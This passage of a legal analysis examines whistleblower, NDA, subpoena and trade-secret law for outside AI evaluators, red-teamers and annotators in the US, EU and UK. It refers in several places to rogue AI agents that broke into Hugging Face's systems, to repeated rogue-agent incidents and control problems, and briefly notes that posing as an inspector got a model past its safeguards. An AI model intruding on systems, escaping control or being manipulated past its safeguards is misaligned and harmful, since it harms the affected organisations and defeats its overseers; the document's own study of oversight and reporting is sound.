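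A report must also concern either a breach of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or that escapes its developer's or user's control. The Institute for Law & AI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and that nobody can calculate such numbers reliably for a new technology.

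Covered employees have fairly strong rights. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have fired her anyway. A judge deciding whether to block a dismissal temporarily must consider whether it would discourage other employees from reporting. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who reports a concern monthly updates on what they are doing about it, and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

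It is less clear whether she could recover damages. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a guide for employers from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says covered employees can claim them, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts lawsuits over which remedies exist. The whistleblower section mentions court orders and legal fees but not damages. Damages are still likely because the section preserves remedies available under other state laws, but a court may have to settle the question. The Institute for Law & AI puts the state's own fine for retaliation at no more than $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

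Employees who do not work on safety can still report that a developer has broken SB 53, under California's older whistleblower law. This is useful because SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Each large developer must also publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. An evaluator would be the first to notice if a company exaggerated her role. But she isn't the developer's employee, so neither law would clearly stop it from cutting off her access after she reported this.

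A red-teamer can still report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, which SB 53 requires to take such reports from any member of the public. Most of these incidents involve harm that has already happened. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The Act does not suspend an NDA for a member of the public who reports, so a red-teamer who reported this way would need the trade-secret immunity or a judge who declined to enforce the NDA.

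### New York and the federal bill

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents to the state. Early versions protected whistleblowers, but the law as passed does not.

New York has less need than California to extend whistleblower protection to contractors, because its general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, already covers them. It protects a contractor who reports a practice she reasonably believes is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI notes that serious harm to even one person can be enough. Before going to a public body, she must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a chance to fix the problem, with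 exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. When the RAISE Act takes effect, a developer's failure to report a safety incident will also be a breach of law that a contractor can report.

The law was not written for people the developer doesn't pay. An unpaid tester would struggle to show that she is a contractor in the developer's business, and the law would probably protect a METR employee only against METR.

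The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply a rule similar to New York's nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with colleagues from both parties in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company has broken no law. Employers couldn't use a contract to make people waive this right. Congress hasn't passed the bill. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

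### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects the widest range of people, including the self-employed, volunteers, unpaid trainees, staff of contractors and suppliers, and people whose work has finished or not yet begun. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. In November 2025, the European AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an online channel for reporting such breaches.

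Under the Directive, a person who reasonably believes that a disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach is also not liable for breaking an NDA, and she can't sign this protection away. The Directive also protects organisations connected with her through work, and it counts cancelling a contract for services as retaliation. If a researcher at an evaluation organisation reported a developer and the developer then ended its agreement with her employer, the employer might have a claim. None of the American laws in the table clearly gives the employer such a claim.

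But the Directive protects reports about breaches of law, or about conduct that defeats the law's purpose. It does not cover reports of danger alone. Member states also wrote their own versions, and it is unclear how these apply to someone in Boston who tests a California company's model that Europeans use.

In the UK, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken the law, provided they reasonably believe the report is in the public interest. Any contract term that would stop a protected report is void. The Act doesn't cover volunteers or people who run their own business, but its extended definition of "worker" includes many people supplied through a third party on terms they didn't set themselves. An annotator who works for a developer through a contractor company could reasonably claim to fit this definition,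 whatever her agreement calls her.

Workers have the easiest path if they report to a regulator on an official list, and each listed regulator covers its own subjects. The list includes Members of Parliament but not the AI Security Institute, the government body that knows the most about frontier models.

### A physician and a dangerous dose

Suppose a rheumatologist in San Francisco grades medical answers through a contractor company and doesn't know which developer the work is for. In several conversations the model tells a patient with arthritis to take methotrexate every day. Arthritis patients take this drug once a week, and the same dose taken daily can kill. She marks the answers as dangerous and tells the project manager. Two months later she still sees the same mistake. She can't tell whether the public is already using the model.

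The expert has done nothing wrong so far, because she sent both the grades and the message through the project's own channels. She now wants to tell an authority, but no law sets a general standard of accuracy for a chatbot's medical answers, so she has no obvious breach to report.

This rules out most of the protection she would have in California. SB 53 doesn't cover her because she is a contractor. Even if she were the developer's head of safety, it wouldn't cover this danger, however many people it harmed, because a wrong dose doesn't involve a weapon, an autonomous crime or a loss of control. Deaths spread over thousands of separate conversations also wouldn't count as a single incident. California's older whistleblower law covers only employees, and only reports of illegal conduct. The SEC rule would help only if someone had misled investors.

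The trade-secret immunity is her best chance, but she must genuinely suspect a violation of the law. A lawyer might find one. If the developer advertises the model as reliable for medical questions and knows about the error, the advertising could be deceptive, which is a matter for the Federal Trade Commission. If the developer markets the model for choosing treatments, the model may need approval as a medical device. She doesn't have to prove either violation, and the immunity covers both what she tells the lawyer and what the lawyer tells an official. But both theories depend on how the developer sells the product, and she doesn't know who the developer is.

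The same physician would be better protected in New York. Section 740 covers contractors, the danger is specific, and she has already told a supervisor. If the contractor company ended her contract after she wrote to the state health department, she could sue it. Her case would be harder if the model were an unreleased version that no patient had used, since the company could argue that grading exists to find such mistakes before anyone gets hurt.

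In London, she would have to show that she was a worker rather than a business, but then the danger to patients would be enough. In Dublin, her status wouldn't be a problem, but she would need to connect the wrong dose to a breach of EU law, such as the rules on medical devices.

The gap is therefore widest for contractors in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, who see a danger that is not clearly illegal. The federal bill would close much of it, because the physician reported a specific danger and nobody responded. Until it passes, she would be safest if she could reproduce the error on a public chatbot from her own account and report that, without mentioning what she saw at work. The developer could still object to her choice of questions, as it could with the virologist's.

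### Telling an evaluator instead

Three dismissals at OpenAI show why it matters whom an expert tells. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. They were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

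Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI while METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email.

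In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter on 8 October to three of OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond the mandates of their jobs. By their account, Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's existing policies while the company was still working out its rules for the investigation. Balesni had been discussing commitments with other companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and he had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked for it to be removed. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she reported it within minutes. They also denied leaking information to the press.

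OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several clear violations of its rules on handling information. It did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. The next day, the company publicly called the conduct a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

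Later reports pointed to a different recipient. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) described a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert over Signal. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. So METR may not have been the main issue, or may have been the main issue only for Korbak. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside, presumably meaning without permission, since METR couldn't have investigated the attack without learning confidential details. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and others would have little to check if the messages have disappeared.

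On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI about its "decision to fire apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. The researchers say they were doing their jobs, which doesn't fit well with the word "whistleblowers". If OpenAI had authorised what they shared, they broke no rule. If it hadn't, American whistleblower law would give them little help, because neither METR nor Redwood Research is a government authority.

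They were probably covered employees under SB 53, since their work was to assess these risks. If one of them had sent the Attorney General a document about a model that was becoming impossible to monitor, and had reasonably believed that it showed a catastrophic danger, OpenAI could not lawfully have fired that person for it. The protection would not have applied if the document had gone to METR. The trade-secret immunity also covers only disclosures to government officials and lawyers, and the SEC rule covers only communications with the SEC's own staff.

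If an employee told both METR and the state, OpenAI could say it had fired her for telling METR. But if she showed that her report to the state contributed to the decision, the company would have to prove that it would have fired her anyway.

The distinction makes some sense. Whistleblower reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General must weigh trade secrets and security before passing them on. He can also act on what he learns. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* seeks penalties and a court order against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. METR can't sue anyone on the public's behalf, and its own NDA may stop it from repeating what an employee tells it.

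METR's staff are far more likely than a regulator to understand a technical warning. The Institute for Law & AI says that the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General need specialist expertise to judge reports about AI, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. A researcher with an early and uncertain worry about how a model reasons may get a much better answer from another researcher. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would at least tell staff when they may have such a conversation.

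UK law is more flexible. A worker can sometimes report a concern to a private organisation and keep her legal protection, for example if she has already raised it with her employer and the disclosure was reasonable in the circumstances. A tribunal would consider how serious the danger was and who received the information. Disclosure to an evaluation organisation with relevant expertise and a record of keeping information confidential would be easier to defend than disclosure to a newspaper.

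An outside expert in California has no such option. If the rheumatologist took her methotrexate answers to METR, she would break her NDA and no statute would protect her. Korbak could at least argue that OpenAI had asked him to talk to METR.

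## Testifying and answering official demands for documents

When an authority asks an expert for information, her obligations depend mostly on whether it can compel her to answer. If a committee invites her to testify, her NDA still applies. A valid subpoena, which is a formal order to give evidence or hand over documents, overrides the NDA. A request from a foreign legislature normally has no more force than an invitation, though that can change if she travels there.

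The table assumes that the expert lives in the United States and signed an American developer's NDA.

| Who asks | Must she answer? | Does the NDA give way? | What protects the secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee, by invitation | No | No | She leaves them out unless the developer consents |
| Congressional committee, by subpoena | Yes | Yes | The committee can close the session, but no court supervises it |
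| Court, by subpoena | Yes, unless a judge cancels or narrows it | Yes | A protective order |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC), by formal demand | Yes, unless the FTC or a court narrows it | Yes | Federal law limits what the FTC can publish |
| European AI Office | No, because its powers apply to developers | No | Officials have a legal duty of confidentiality |
| UK parliamentary committee | No, unless she is in the UK | No | The committee can take evidence in private |

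### Invitations to testify

On 30 September 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, prompted largely by the Hugging Face incident. *Rogue AI* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs, 2026) lists METR's president, Chris Painter, and Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, among the witnesses. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said Sam Altman had declined an invitation, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

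Altman, Painter and Hobbhahn were all free to decline to testify, so an exception for disclosures "required by law", like the one in OpenAI's excerpts, wouldn't cover a witness in their position. She would need the developer's consent to reveal anything confidential. Committees usually post written testimony online, so a contract that requires approval before any publication would probably require her to send the company her statement first. Even if the company checked only for secrets, it would be reviewing testimony about itself, and senators could reasonably ask her whether anyone had approved the text.

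A witness can avoid most of this by relying on public information. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) covered the Hugging Face incident, wider patterns in the risks from AI agents, and ways to anticipate the next incident. By then, much of what METR knew about the attack was public. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had released their analysis in late August, as OpenAI published its own technical report (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Painter could discuss those findings without asking OpenAI again.

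Hobbhahn also used public examples. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), he writes that Claude sped up the code for training a small model by a factor of 3 in May 2025 and 52 in April 2026. He adds that Claude leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, and links to Anthropic's site for the figure. He also mentions a mathematical result from an unreleased OpenAI model. An NDA normally wouldn't prevent that if OpenAI had announced the result, because the result would then be public even though the model wasn't.

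Preparing for senators' questions is harder than preparing a written statement. If a senator asks whether any company has its agents under control, a witness who has worked inside two of the companies may reveal something confidential by answering, or by refusing to. She can say that she has confidentiality duties, offer to ask the developers for permission to answer, and reply in writing after the hearing, which committees often allow.

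A witness without the same confidentiality duties may be able to say more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who resigned partly to speak more freely, told the hearing that there had been several incidents with rogue groups of agents, and that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one, with six days on the premises (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park while being barred from asking about the other dinosaur escapes. METR's agreement didn't bind him, although any promises he made as an employee still might have.

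A private briefing does not release an invited witness from her NDA either, because telling a senator a secret in private is still a disclosure. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) describes plans for a private briefing on 16 September with Cotra and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark. But a developer might let an evaluator share a redacted finding in such a briefing that it would not allow in a public transcript.

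A 2018 California law, section 1670.11 of the Civil Code, voids contract terms that waive a person's right to testify about the other party's alleged crimes when an agency or "the legislature" has asked that person in writing to attend. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify, since California's computer-access law carries criminal penalties. However, "the legislature" may mean only California's, so a witness would be taking a risk by relying on this section to testify to the US Senate. The section also wouldn't protect testimony about a dangerous model if no crime was alleged.

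### Subpoenas and court orders

The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a California court over the Hugging Face attack. According to Liu, the nonprofit alleges that OpenAI broke the state's computer-access law and wants an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". If the case goes ahead, either side might want evidence from the outside researchers who investigated the attack.

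If one of them receives a subpoena for her notes, she can't refuse just because she signed an NDA, since two private parties can't agree to keep evidence from a court. The contract still affects how she responds. She should check with a lawyer that the subpoena is valid, notify OpenAI in writing at once, and wait until the response date to hand anything over. OpenAI is already a party to this suit and would probably hear of the subpoena anyway, but in a case between two other companies, her notice might be the developer's only warning.

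In federal court, an expert who receives a subpoena for documents has at most 14 days to object in writing, and state courts have their own deadlines. If she tells the developer on the thirteenth day, she may technically have given notice but left the company almost no time to act. Once notified, the developer should ask the judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena. The expert need not argue on the company's behalf that the material is secret unless her contract requires it.

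Federal rules also give outside experts some protection. A judge can cancel or limit a subpoena that seeks an expert's opinion if no party hired her, the opinion came from a study no party requested, and it doesn't describe the specific events in dispute. A researcher who watched agents break into a system is a witness to those events, but a virologist who once tested an older model for the same company could argue that the parties should hire their own expert. The judge can also order the party seeking the expert's evidence to pay her reasonably for it.

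If the judge does require the evidence, a protective order can limit who sees it. Typically, the expert or the developer marks documents as confidential, and the order lets only the judge, the lawyers, and approved specialists read the most sensitive ones, so a competitor's lawyers might read a document that its engineers can't. The parties ask the judge to seal confidential court filings, and they return or destroy their copies when the case ends. Anyone who breaks the order can be punished for contempt of court. The order doesn't guarantee secrecy at trial, because judges usually need stronger reasons to close a courtroom than to restrict documents beforehand.

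A congressional subpoena also overrides the NDA, but the developer has fewer ways to protect its secrets than in court. In 1975 the Supreme Court refused to block a Senate subpoena for an organisation's bank records, because the Constitution shields members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work. A witness who defies a valid subpoena risks prosecution for contempt of Congress and up to a year in prison. Senate rules let a committee vote to close a hearing to protect some kinds of commercial information. But the developer would have little recourse if a senator later repeated the information in a speech, whereas a lawyer who violated a protective order by repeating it could be punished.

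Some committees issue a "friendly" subpoena to a witness who is willing to talk but worried about her contract. The subpoena makes her testimony legally required, so an exception like OpenAI's should apply. She would still have to notify the company if the contract requires it, and answer only the questions the subpoena covers. A developer could complain that she arranged the subpoena herself, but suing her for complying with a Senate subpoena would be awkward.

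An evaluator may sometimes be unable to warn the developer about a demand for testimony or documents. A witness before a federal grand jury, which decides whether to bring criminal charges, can normally tell the developer about her subpoena because the secrecy rule binds the jurors and prosecutors but not her. But in some other investigations a court can order her to stay silent, and that order overrides the notice clause in her contract.

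### Helping investigators without a subpoena

Investigators often phone an expert and ask them to talk voluntarily, a request that falls between an invitation to testify and a subpoena. American courts have sometimes stopped companies from using private agreements to prevent such conversations, but this protection has limits.

In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), the federal appeals court in Boston upheld an order stopping a drug company from enforcing settlement terms that barred employees from helping the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission investigate sexual harassment. The court reasoned that the terms would seriously hamper the agency's work. An exception for subpoenas would have been a poor substitute, because an agency often doesn't know whom to subpoena until somebody talks to it.

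In *In re JDS Uniphase* (2002), shareholders suing a technology company for fraud wanted to interview former employees who had signed confidentiality agreements. A federal judge in northern California let the former employees help, but only with information unrelated to trade secrets or other confidential business information. That limit would greatly restrict what an evaluator could share, since nearly everything she learns at a developer is confidential business information.

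The federal appeals court that covers California was stricter in *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011). An employee had copied tens of thousands of pages of her employer's documents to support a fraud suit. The court upheld the company's claim for breach of contract and said that public policy wouldn't excuse copying on that scale, even if it could excuse some copying. A red-teamer who gave an investigator two relevant transcripts would have a better argument than one who handed over her whole hard drive.

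None of these cases involved an AI evaluator, and all of them involved alleged violations of particular laws. It would be harder to persuade a judge to set aside an NDA for a general inquiry into whether AI is becoming dangerous, even though such an inquiry might matter more to the public. Developers can also fairly argue that evaluators would get less access if a phone call from any official released them from their promises. Requiring a subpoena partly addresses this concern, because the official has to specify what she wants and the developer can object.

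### What the FTC and the European AI Office can demand

In 2026, the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, demanded documents and testimony from AI companies. It can use the same power to demand them from outside experts. When it investigates unfair or deceptive business practices, it can send a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena, to any person or organisation that may have relevant information. That could be METR, a contractor company such as Mercor, or an individual physician.

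An expert who receives an FTC demand has at most 20 days to ask the agency to cancel or narrow it. If she refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The FTC generally can't publish what she supplies without her consent, except in legal proceedings, but it can't use this rule to withhold the material from Congress. An expert who wants to cooperate should ask for a formal demand, because a letter requesting voluntary help doesn't have the same force.

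This could help the rheumatologist who saw a model recommend taking methotrexate every day. If she reported the mistake on her own initiative, the trade-secret immunity would cover her report only if she suspected a violation of law. If the FTC investigated the developer's medical advertising and sent her a demand, she would have to answer it. But if the contractor company bans her from keeping records, she might have only her memory to rely on. The FTC could get the graded answers from the company, along with the names of other physicians who had seen the mistake.

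The FTC's investigation would still have to fall within its powers, and an agent breaking into another company's computers isn't obviously a consumer-protection problem. Two experts quoted in Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, say no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face attack. As far as they know, everyone who examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. If such a body existed, an evaluator's NDA would matter much less after a serious incident.

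The European AI Office has more expertise, but its compulsory powers apply to developers. The AI Act lets the European Commission, which includes the office, require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act gives it no matching power to demand notes from an evaluator, but it can ask the developer for the evaluator's report, including passages that the public version omits.

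The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models asks companies that sign it to include available reports from outside evaluators in their submissions to the AI Office, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. An NDA already in place can therefore limit what the office routinely receives. A developer would find it harder to refuse a formal demand under the AI Act, because its contract with an evaluator wouldn't excuse it from complying with the law.

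If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can test the model, appoint independent experts to do it, and require access to the model, including its source code. These experts would get their access from a public authority and would owe it confidentiality under the Act, so they wouldn't need the developer's permission to report to the office. Anyone who had already tested the model for its developer might be a poor choice, because that work could raise doubts about her independence and her old NDA might restrict her use of what she had learned.

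### Anthropic and the UK Parliament

The UK case began with METR's redacted report on research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was already running an inquiry into AI and had questioned senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on 13 October. On 27 November its chairman, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic to provide the unredacted report by 4 December, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). The committee wanted to know the basis for each redaction and was willing to receive the missing material in another form.

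Anthropic refused on the last day. White called METR's findings serious and broadly agreed with its conclusions, but gave the same commercial reason for withholding all the missing material. The letter didn't call the information a trade secret or cite any law that entitled Anthropic to withhold it.

Byrne then narrowed his request to a confidential copy, and said Anthropic's reasoning added to his concern that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. This was a good reply to Anthropic's letter as written, because the company had explained why competitors shouldn't see the material but not why the committee's eleven or so MPs shouldn't. Anthropic's best remaining argument would be that the committee might leak the report or later decide to publish it.

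A dispute over Facebook's documents shows why a company might worry about such demands. In November 2018, another Commons committee learned that Ted Kramer, an American software developer suing Facebook in California, was visiting London with internal Facebook documents that a court there had sealed. The committee ordered him to hand them over and warned him that he could be fined or imprisoned. He complied, and the committee published about 250 pages the next month. The California judge angrily demanded an explanation from Kramer and his lawyers.

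The committee got its documents because Kramer was in the country. Commons committees can order people in the UK to attend and produce papers, but not people abroad. Even in the UK, enforcement is weak. The Commons hasn't fined anyone since 1666, and in 2019 it only admonished Dominic Cummings, a political adviser, after finding him in contempt for refusing to appear. Byrne's two letters to Anthropic were requests, not orders. Byrne's committee could summon White, who heads Anthropic's UK business, but White may not have the full report.

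METR wrote the report, so the committee could ask METR for it instead. METR says Anthropic's right to redact covered the published post. That leaves open whether METR could show an official body the full text in private, which depends on the rest of its agreement with Anthropic. An agreement that stopped METR from publishing the information would be unlikely to let it send copies to whomever it liked, and a request from a foreign committee wouldn't normally count as a legal requirement for an organisation in California.

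If METR sent the report, the rule that British courts can't question proceedings in Parliament would probably protect it from a lawsuit in the UK. A California court wouldn't have to apply that rule to a contract between two American organisations. Anthropic could also end METR's access without suing. If a METR employee visited London with the report, the committee could try to obtain it the way it obtained documents from Kramer, but this would probably make evaluators reluctant to travel there with their laptops.

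The easiest solution would be for Anthropic to let METR brief the committee in private, perhaps without leaving a copy. Until then, METR could still submit written evidence by the committee's deadline of 10 January 2027. It could explain its published conclusions, go through its table of the kinds of evidence Anthropic removed, and tell MPs which of their questions the missing passages would help to answer, as long as the explanation revealed nothing confidential.

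## Working on evaluations of other developers

A use restriction in an expert's old NDA, like the one in OpenAI's excerpts, can limit what she does for a rival developer even if she is free to work there. After she returns her documents at the end of a project, she still knows which questions made the first developer's model fail and how that developer built its grading guide.

### What a chemist takes to the next job

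Suppose a chemist spends March 2027 testing whether one developer's unreleased model would help an untrained person make a toxic gas. In September a rival developer hires her to run the same test on its model. Her agreement with the first developer has a use restriction as broad as OpenAI's and makes her findings confidential.

| What she brings | Example | Can she use it in September? |
|---|---|---|
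| General skill | She has become good at noticing when a model's procedure looks right but leaves out a step that a beginner would need | Yes |
| Remembered confidential detail | She recalls that the first model refused a question until she posed as a factory inspector | Probably not, unless the detail has become public |
| Retained documents | She still has the grading guide and a spreadsheet of her questions and the model's scores | No, and keeping them may itself break the agreement |

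Most of the difficulty is with what she remembers, since few developers would object to her using the skill and few lawyers would defend her keeping the grading guide. She can try role-play on the rival's model because red-teamers have long known that it can get a model past its safeguards. But the fact that the inspector story worked on the first developer's model is confidential. If she starts with the inspector in September because it worked in March, she is using that fact, although nobody watching her could tell.

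The grading guide raises a similar problem. Suppose the first developer's guide gave most of the marks for describing how to purify the product, and the rival asks her to write its guide. She may give purification the same weight because any competent chemist would. If the first developer complained, she would want dated notes showing how she decided each mark from textbooks and her own laboratory work.

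The developer has a fair reason for the restriction. It paid for her questions, and otherwise a rival could get the results for free and learn where the first model is weak. This reason is much weaker when she remembers a working attack, because the rival's model may stay vulnerable to an attack its own tester knows about. Anthropic accepted a similar point about software flaws when it let its Mythos partners warn other organisations. The chemist could ask the first developer for permission to try the inspector story elsewhere, but her contract with the rival might end before she got an answer.

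### When a secrecy clause works as a non-compete

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. Courts there have traditionally not applied it to ordinary confidentiality clauses. The employment law firm Littler cites decisions from 1987 and 2008 that let employers protect proprietary information and customer lists.

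In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court found that a secrecy clause was too broad. Richard Brown had worked for a company that used computers to profit from small differences in share prices. Littler reports that an arbitrator ruled he broke his NDA by attaching information about the company's profits and bonus calculations to a court filing. The NDA covered almost anything usable in the company's business, except information that was already public or that Brown could prove, from his own written records, he had known before he joined.

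The court reversed the decision. According to Littler, it considered the first exception meaningless because the public doesn't know how this kind of trading works, and called the demand for written records absurd. Together the clauses formed a "de facto noncompete provision" that barred Brown from the securities business for life. But the company hadn't defended the breadth of its definition. It argued only that the arbitrator did not have to rule on the point, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. A developer would defend its clause, so another court might hear a stronger case for it.

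Like Brown's agreement, OpenAI's confidentiality clause requires a tester to be able to show that she already had the information. But it protects information about one company, while Brown's agreement covered nearly everything useful in his field. The chemist could still teach, run a laboratory and test the rival's model with new questions, so a California court would probably uphold most of a clause like this against her. She would have a better chance if the developer claimed that her general methods for questioning a model were its secret forever. She wouldn't have to show that she had lost her whole profession, because in 2008 the state's Supreme Court refused to make an exception for narrow restraints on employees.

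An evaluation organisation has less protection than an employee. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the same court held that restraints in contracts between businesses are void only if they are unreasonable, judged by their effects on competition. METR would probably have to meet that harder test to challenge a use restriction. A freelance chemist might fall under either rule, depending on whether a judge saw her as a worker or as a small business.

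California law is also less strict about limits that apply only while the job lasts. OpenAI bars staff supplied by a subcontractor from doing similar work for another lab at the same time, and that rule is more likely to stand than a ban that continued after the job ended. The rule wouldn't affect the chemist, whose two projects were six months apart, but it could affect an annotator who works for several clients every week.

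Most other US states enforce non-competes that are reasonable in length and scope, although some of their courts also strike down overly broad NDAs. In *TLS Management v. Rodríguez-Toledo* (2020), the federal appeals court in Boston, applying Puerto Rican law, refused to enforce an NDA against a former tax consultant because it covered his general knowledge and public information. Minnesota has banned new non-competes since July 2023, even for independent contractors, but its law expressly excludes NDAs from the ban. In 2024 the FTC issued a rule that would have treated an NDA as a non-compete if it was broad enough to stop someone from taking another job. A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule before it took effect, and the FTC dropped its appeal in 2025.

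Some states also let a company argue that a person will inevitably use its trade secrets in a similar job. In 1995 a federal appeals court in Chicago used this reasoning to keep a former PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker for several months, although he hadn't signed a non-compete. California's courts reject the argument. Under federal trade secret law, a judge can't block someone from taking a job merely because of what they know.

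English courts let a former employee use what he remembers unless it amounts to a trade secret or his contract validly restricts it. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), a sales manager set up a rival business using what he knew about his old employer's customers, prices and delivery routes, and the Court of Appeal let him continue. But the court added that an employee who deliberately memorises a customer list for later use breaks his duty to his employer. A chemist who learned a grading guide by heart before returning it would probably be treated the same way. An English court can enforce a contract that restricts more than the general law does only if the restrictions are reasonable.

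The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects employees' freedom to use experience and skills "honestly acquired in the normal course of their employment". That would help a chemist employed by a developer in Paris. It is less clear that it would help a self-employed chemist, and many expert annotators are self-employed.

### Lawsuits over what people carried across

In the best-known trade secret suit between companies that supply experts to AI developers, Scale AI sued its rival Mercor and Eugene Ling, who had run client engagements at Scale before joining Mercor, on 3 September 2025. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports Scale's allegation that Ling took more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies for a large customer, and shared them with Mercor. Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025) adds that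 he allegedly copied them to a personal Google Drive while he was in touch with Mercor. Surya Midha, a co-founder of Mercor, told Claims Journal (2025) that the company had hired many people from Scale but had no interest in its secrets, and was investigating.

Scale's claim, like the example of the chemist's spreadsheet, involves files that a court can examine to see when someone copied them. Scale would find it far harder to sue a chemist who had written questions on its platform and then wrote similar ones for Mercor, because it would have to identify the secret, show that the secret had value, and prove that the new questions came from it.

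Another suit suggests that a developer can ask an expert about her past work without automatically becoming liable. xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled on 15 June that asking a new hire about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft. She dismissed the case for the second time, now without letting xAI amend its complaint.

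The ruling protects the company that asks the question, but the person who answers may still break her own agreement. A chemist in an introductory call with the rival should expect to be asked what she has tested before. She can describe her field and her methods, but if she says which chemicals the first model handled badly, she has disclosed confidential information, whatever the rival meant by asking.

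### How METR keeps developers' secrets apart

METR has run pilot assessments with five competing companies, so it constantly faces the chemist's problem. Its published policy, accurate as of 17 February 2026, includes the six confidentiality levels, the animal codenames and the limits on who can read a model's output. For each evaluation, METR also makes a secret copy of its testing and analysis code that only the people on that evaluation can open, because the changes a researcher makes to get the best out of a model can reveal how the model works.

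At METR, details about a particular model stay with the people who tested it. METR shares its general methods, tasks and infrastructure more widely among its staff, who improve the methods, and it eventually publishes much of this work. This roughly follows the distinction between the chemist's skill and the confidential information she remembers.

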